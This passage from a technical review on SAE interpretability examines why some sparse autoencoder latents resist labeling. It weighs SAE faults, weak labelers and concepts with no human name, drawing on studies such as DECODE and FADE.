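- the formula for the score, the pass mark, and whether the researchers chose the pass mark before seeing the results
- the scores of labels assigned to the wrong latents, on the same test

A label's score can depend on whether it is tested on new excerpts. For their automated scores, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had Gemini Flash predict activations on the same passages it had used to write the labels. It couldn't see the activations while predicting, but a label that described only those passages could still score well. The comparison between types of SAE is more reliable than the scores, since every type had the same advantage.

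Readers can compare percentages from human ratings only if they know how many ratings are behind each one and how uncertain answers were counted. Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 405 ratings, 135 for each of three types of SAE. If half of the answers were "yes", each percentage would have a margin of error of about eight points, and a difference between two types would have to be about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. Counting "maybe" as "yes" could also change the percentages.

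The most useful addition would be a file listing how many active and how many inactive excerpts the scorer got right for each latent. Readers could then calculate ordinary or balanced accuracy and the unlabeled share at any pass mark. A summary could read: "We drew 1,000 latents at random. Forty never fired. Of the other 960, 312 had a balanced accuracy below 0.8 on 100 active and 100 random inactive excerpts." In this example, the unlabeled share is 32.5% if the latents that never fired are excluded and 35.2% if they are counted as unlabeled.

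## How much of the residue is due to the labeler

Researchers can't tell from the unlabeled share why its latents failed, even when the share is well documented. They can narrow down the reasons by improving the labels as far as possible and then examining the residue, meaning the latents that still fail.

### The residue as an upper bound

Suppose a pipeline writes k labels for latent i, with scores s_i1 to s_ik. The latent stays in the residue only if every score is below the pass mark t, so the residue as a share of all N latents is

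R_k(t) = (number of latents with max(s_i1, …, s_ik) < t) / N

Trying another label can't lower a latent's best score, so the residue can only shrink or stay the same as k, the number of labels tried per latent, grows. The same is true of adding another test if a latent needs to pass only one. For example, Paulo and colleagues found that intervention scoring explains latents that other tests miss. A latent that no label can describe should stay in the residue however many labels the pipeline tries, so the residue is an upper bound on the share of such latents.

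The bound fails if wrong labels can pass. Let D be the share of latents that defy labeling, φ the probability that such a latent passes anyway, and β the share of the other latents that still lack a passing label. Then

R = D(1 − φ) + (1 − D)β

The second term can't be negative, so D is at most R/(1 − φ). If the residue R is 25% and there are no false passes (φ = 0), at most 25% of latents can't be labeled. If φ is 30%, the limit rises to about 36%. Korznikov and colleagues found that about 30% of latents with random encoder directions passed at a pass mark of 0.7.

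Trying many labels makes false passes more likely. If a wrong label has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one of ten wrong labels will pass about 40% of the time. Retesting the top-scoring label on new excerpts reduces the chance of a false pass to about 2%. A good label can also fail the retest by chance, but that only enlarges the residue, so the bound still holds.

New excerpts don't help if the test is flawed. A label that names only a broad topic will pass again if the new inactive excerpts are also random. The mark-counting rule in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* would work just as well on new excerpts that the same software marked.

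When each latent gets only one labeling attempt, the share left unlabeled is probably well above the share that can't be interpreted. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* tests agents that revise their labels after experiments on new text. On hard-to-interpret latents, the agents' labels gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods. The agents also explained some latents that had puzzled the researchers, including one that is active on tokens representing conceptual parallelism. The paper concludes that some latents thought to be uninterpretable are only hard to label in one attempt. However, an average gain in accuracy doesn't show how many latents crossed a pass mark.

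### Sorting 16,384 latents by cause

With their tool DECODE, Kim and colleagues tried to divide the failures between the explainers and the SAE. They used an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each latent had labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each label had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. Three interpretability researchers independently sorted the latents in three stages:

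1. They compared latents with similar decoder directions, looking for pairs that split one concept arbitrarily ("incoherent splitting"). In one pair, a latent fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent.
2. For each remaining latent they inspected, they read the exemplars and judged whether the labels described them well.
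3. If the labels did not, they decided what had gone wrong. The labels might have missed a pattern in spelling or wording ("missed syntax") or in topic or tone ("missed context"), or the exemplars might have had no common pattern ("noisy activation").

Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgments in about two hours. A classifier then used each expert's judgments to sort the rest of the latents.

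| Category | Source of the failure | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | None | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy activation | SAE | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Incoherent splitting | SAE | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Missed syntax | Explainers | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | Explainers | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

The explainers missed a pattern in 5% to 9% of all latents. These misses account for 10% of the failures (latents that were not well-explained) for the first expert and 16% for the other two. By this count, the SAE caused at least five in six failures, and better explainers would fix few of them.

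The scorer has almost no effect on this division. The experts judged the labels by reading them, and two of the three said that the scores had little or no influence on their decisions, so a latent with a correct but low-scoring label could still count as well-explained. The division also counts the "sta" and "state" latents as SAE failures even though their labels were accurate, so an ordinary unlabeled share would not include them.

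### Problems with the 10–16% estimate

The estimate depends heavily on the classifier, because each expert placed only about 100 latents in a final category by hand. As a check, one of the researchers, with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8, relabeled the 233 latents that at least one expert had sorted. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this reference set using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many borderline latents, so the classifier is probably more accurate on the full SAE, but nobody has measured how much more.

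The classifier may also be biased toward judging that a latent has no pattern. In the last two stages, it receives statistics on the label scores, the latent's activations and the agreement between explainers, but no text. If three explainers all miss a pattern and guess differently, their labels will score low and disagree, and the classifier will be unable to distinguish that latent from one without any pattern.

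Even a modest error of this kind would change the result. If a tenth of the latents in the noisy category had a pattern that the explainers missed, the explainers would account for 19% to 25% of the failures. If a quarter did, they would account for 32% to 37%. The explainers' share could also be overestimated, because the second expert's 1,187 missed-syntax latents come from only six that the expert labeled by hand, while the first expert's total was 70.

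The tool's default settings may have influenced the share of well-explained latents. The tool sends latents whose average score is below a cutoff straight to the failure stage, and the default cutoff divides the latents roughly in half. The experts could change the cutoff and overrule the result for individual latents, but a final split close to 50–50 is weaker evidence if the tool started with a similar split.

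Explainers accounted for a larger share of the failures of single latents that the experts labeled by hand, at 5 of 21 (24%), 9 of 29 (31%) and 6 of 31 (19%). The samples were small, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 49% for 9 of 29, and they weren't random. The tool recommended borderline cases, and its classifier needed at least two examples of every category before it could start. One expert also considered looking for more missed-context latents after seeing how few there were. These choices probably inflated the explainers' share.

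The noisy category may also include latents with a describable role. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that output-centric latents, which are easier to describe by the tokens they promote, and latents with several meanings might need a category of their own. The latent for words about reputation comes from the next layer of the same model, layer 32. An expert who saw only its exemplars would probably have called it noisy.

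People can miss patterns as well. One expert first judged that the labels for a latent about missing things did not fit its exemplars, then noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict. Another expert said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Explainers also struggle with spelling patterns, so people and explainers could both miss a latent for tokens ending in "u". "Noisy activation" is therefore better read as "no pattern found in 20 exemplars".

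### Nineteen inadequate labels out of 50

Parkhamchuk and Payne got a very different result when they reviewed 50 pipeline labels, 19 of which failed. The labels were for the first 50 latents of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and each was compared with one written by a person. To pass, a label had to cover most of the latent's activations, be short, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the output.

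| Problem with the label | Labels | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Weaker activations and near misses among the exemplars |
| Describes the input of an output-centric latent | 7 | A list of promoted tokens |
| Unclear or too wordy | 3 | Rewriting |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Experiments on new text |

All four problems are faults of the label, so by the review's categories the labeler caused every failure. But the review had no category for latents without a pattern, so it can't show how common they are. An inadequate label can also still pass a test, so the 38% is not the share of latents left unlabeled.

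The seven output-centric latents, 14% of the sample (95% interval about 7% to 26%), are the most useful for interpreting the DECODE results. If 14% of the latents in the DECODE study were also output-centric, and the experts had put all of them in the noisy category, the explainers would account for about 40% of the failures instead of 10–16%. The 40% figure is closer to an upper bound than a best guess, since an expert would accept the input labels of some output-centric latents. Still, whether the explainer sees promoted tokens could matter more than which model writes the labels.

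Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the latents themselves limit the scores. In their later comparison of labels for 27 latents, they grouped the latents by token concentration, the share of a latent's total activation that falls on its most common token. The "best" column averages the highest of the three scores for each latent.

| Token concentration | Latents | Best | One-pass pipeline | Agent | Human experts |
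|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

The best score is about 15 points lower for the least concentrated latents than for the most concentrated. Each group has five latents, and the standard deviation between latents is 14 points, so the difference is less than two standard errors.

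If the decline is real, it could have more than one cause. Latents spread over many tokens may mix unrelated patterns, which would be a fault of the SAE. They may also respond to meanings that are harder for an explainer to find and for a scorer to recognize. Heap and colleagues found latents in trained models that respond to many different tokens and still have high label scores, so a wide spread doesn't make a latent impossible to label. Of two broad labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne give as examples, "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68%.

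These figures are upper limits only for the three methods tried, since the script that kept the best of several labels beat both automated methods. Its gain may not reflect better descriptions, though, because Parkhamchuk and Payne report that everything they tried drifted toward gaming the scorer.

### Telling a bad label from a bad latent

*FADE* offers a way to separate the two automatically, by giving each pair of latent and label four scores:

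- **Clarity:** A language model writes texts from the label. The score is high if these texts activate the latent more strongly than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** The model rates real excerpts for whether they contain the labeled concept. The score is high if excerpts with the concept activate the latent more strongly than excerpts without it.
- **Purity:** This uses the same ratings but asks how many of the strongest activations fall on excerpts with the concept.
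- **Faithfulness:** Researchers strengthen or reverse the latent and measure how much more often the concept appears in the model's output.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUC − 1|, which is 0 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation. Purity is average precision. The precision at each excerpt with the concept is the share of excerpts ranked at or above that point that contain the concept, and purity is the mean of these values. Faithfulness compares R₀, the share of outputs containing the concept when the latent is set to zero, with R_max, the highest share at any setting. The score is (R_max − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or 0 if no setting raises the share.

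Different faults tend to produce different combinations of scores.

| Scores | Example | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | "Belt" for a latent that responds to having something "under one's belt" | Label too vague |
| Low responsiveness and purity | A label broader than the latent's concept | Label too broad |
| Lower clarity and purity | A latent that responds to "each" and to many unrelated words | Latent |
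| Low purity | A label that names only the main concept of a latent with several | Latent, or an incomplete label |

The last row shows a limit of the method. *FADE* accepts a label that lists several unrelated concepts, so a longer label could raise the purity of a mixed latent. Purity also depended heavily on the explainer, averaging 0.35 with labels from the small Llama 3.2 1B and 0.73 with labels from GPT-4o on latents from a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A low purity score is therefore good evidence of a problem with the latent itself only after strong explainers have tried to label it.

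The results suggest that many labels on Neuronpedia were at fault. *FADE* compared them with labels from its own pipeline, which used a revised prompt and processed the text differently. With the new labels, average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57, responsiveness from 0.67 to 0.78 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. A cluster of SAE latents also had low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, which *FADE* attributes to labels that are close to the right concept but not precise enough. The averages don't show how many of these latents would fail at a given pass mark.

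### Faulty SAEs, weak labelers or unnamed concepts

The best evidence that the residue is due to the SAEs comes from training them more than once. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across runs. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. A latent that exists only because of the starting weights may not represent any concept an explainer could find.

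*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* connects this instability to label scores. It trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. Stable latents had higher detection scores, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. Removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to account for their lower activation frequency.

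However, unstable latents often have labels. These labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, so many unstable latents seem to respond to simple spelling patterns. As a group, they also span nearly the same subspace in every run, which suggests that each SAE divides a real part of the activations differently. Better labels for individual latents wouldn't fix that, though a description of the whole subspace might.

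Zhang and Wang also found that the latents that contribute most to the activations were less interpretable than the others and more likely to duplicate one another. In the SAEs they tested, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some.

The gains from agents, the vague labels that *FADE* identified and the missing promoted tokens all suggest that the labeler is responsible for some of the residue. So do the intruder tests in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, where people scored below 30% on only one latent in seven, a much smaller share than the 43–46% of latents that the DECODE experts called noisy. However, the SAEs and tests differ, and a latent with several meanings can pass an intruder test.

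Comparing different labels for the same latent can help show whether the labeler or the latent itself is the reason it lacks a good label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that when their agent failed to improve on the original label, the latent was usually poorly defined or had several meanings. For one such latent, the two highest-ranked labels were "Coding snippets and equations" and one about medical research. Their agent flags a latent when very different labels do about equally well. Such a result is reasonable evidence that the latent has several meanings, but it could also mean that no label so far has captured what the subjects have in common.

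A third possibility is that the latent represents a distinction for which people have no concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that language models may use such distinctions. It points out that interpretability methods often start from familiar concepts, which makes unfamiliar ones less likely to turn up. SAE training doesn't start from human concepts, but researchers still tend to judge the resulting latents by whether they can label them.

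Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. If a model could be in infinitely many internal states, there would be uncountably many ways to divide those states into two groups but only countably many finite descriptions, so some divisions would have no description. A real network has a finite number of states N, so each of the 2^N possible divisions can be described in principle, but most descriptions would be far too long to use. The argument shows that indescribable divisions exist, but not that a trained model uses any of them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle whether one does.

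They propose three requirements for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the same internal structure repeatedly, changing it must affect the model's computation or behavior, and attempts to describe it must give weak or inconsistent results while the structure stays stable. A noisy latent that appears in only one SAE would fail the first. Some dense latents might be candidates, since Sun and colleagues say it is hard to rule out that these latents represent an abstract feature people can't interpret.

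### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results for a latent that current pipelines can't label.

| Experiment | If the SAE is at fault | If the labeler is at fault | If the concept has no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the SAE again from other starting weights | The latent often disappears | A similar latent usually appears | A similar latent usually appears |
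| Try stronger explainers with promoted tokens and experiments | No short label passes | A label passes | No short label passes |
| Strengthen or remove the latent | Weak or inconsistent effects | Usually consistent effects | Consistent effects |
| Train a different kind of SAE | Latents that are easier to label replace it | The labeling problem remains | The labeling problem remains |

No single row in the table is enough to show that a latent represents an unnamed concept. Some directions recur in every SAE because the activations vary most along them, and a labeler can also fail on an unstable latent. A labeler's failure doesn't prove that a concept has no name, because the next labeler might find one, as happened with conceptual parallelism. An unnamed concept becomes a plausible explanation only when a latent recurs, has consistent effects, and much better labelers than those in the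 DECODE study still fail to label it.

The easiest way to improve on the 10–16% estimate would be to inspect a random sample of failures by hand. A sample of 200 latents would give the share of failures due to the explainers with a margin of error of at most seven percentage points. The DECODE experts took about one minute per latent in the last stage, so each expert would need roughly three to four hours. They should also see the tokens each latent promotes and be able to test their own text, which one of the DECODE experts requested. Researchers could then retrain the SAE and check whether the latents that still looked noisy reappeared.
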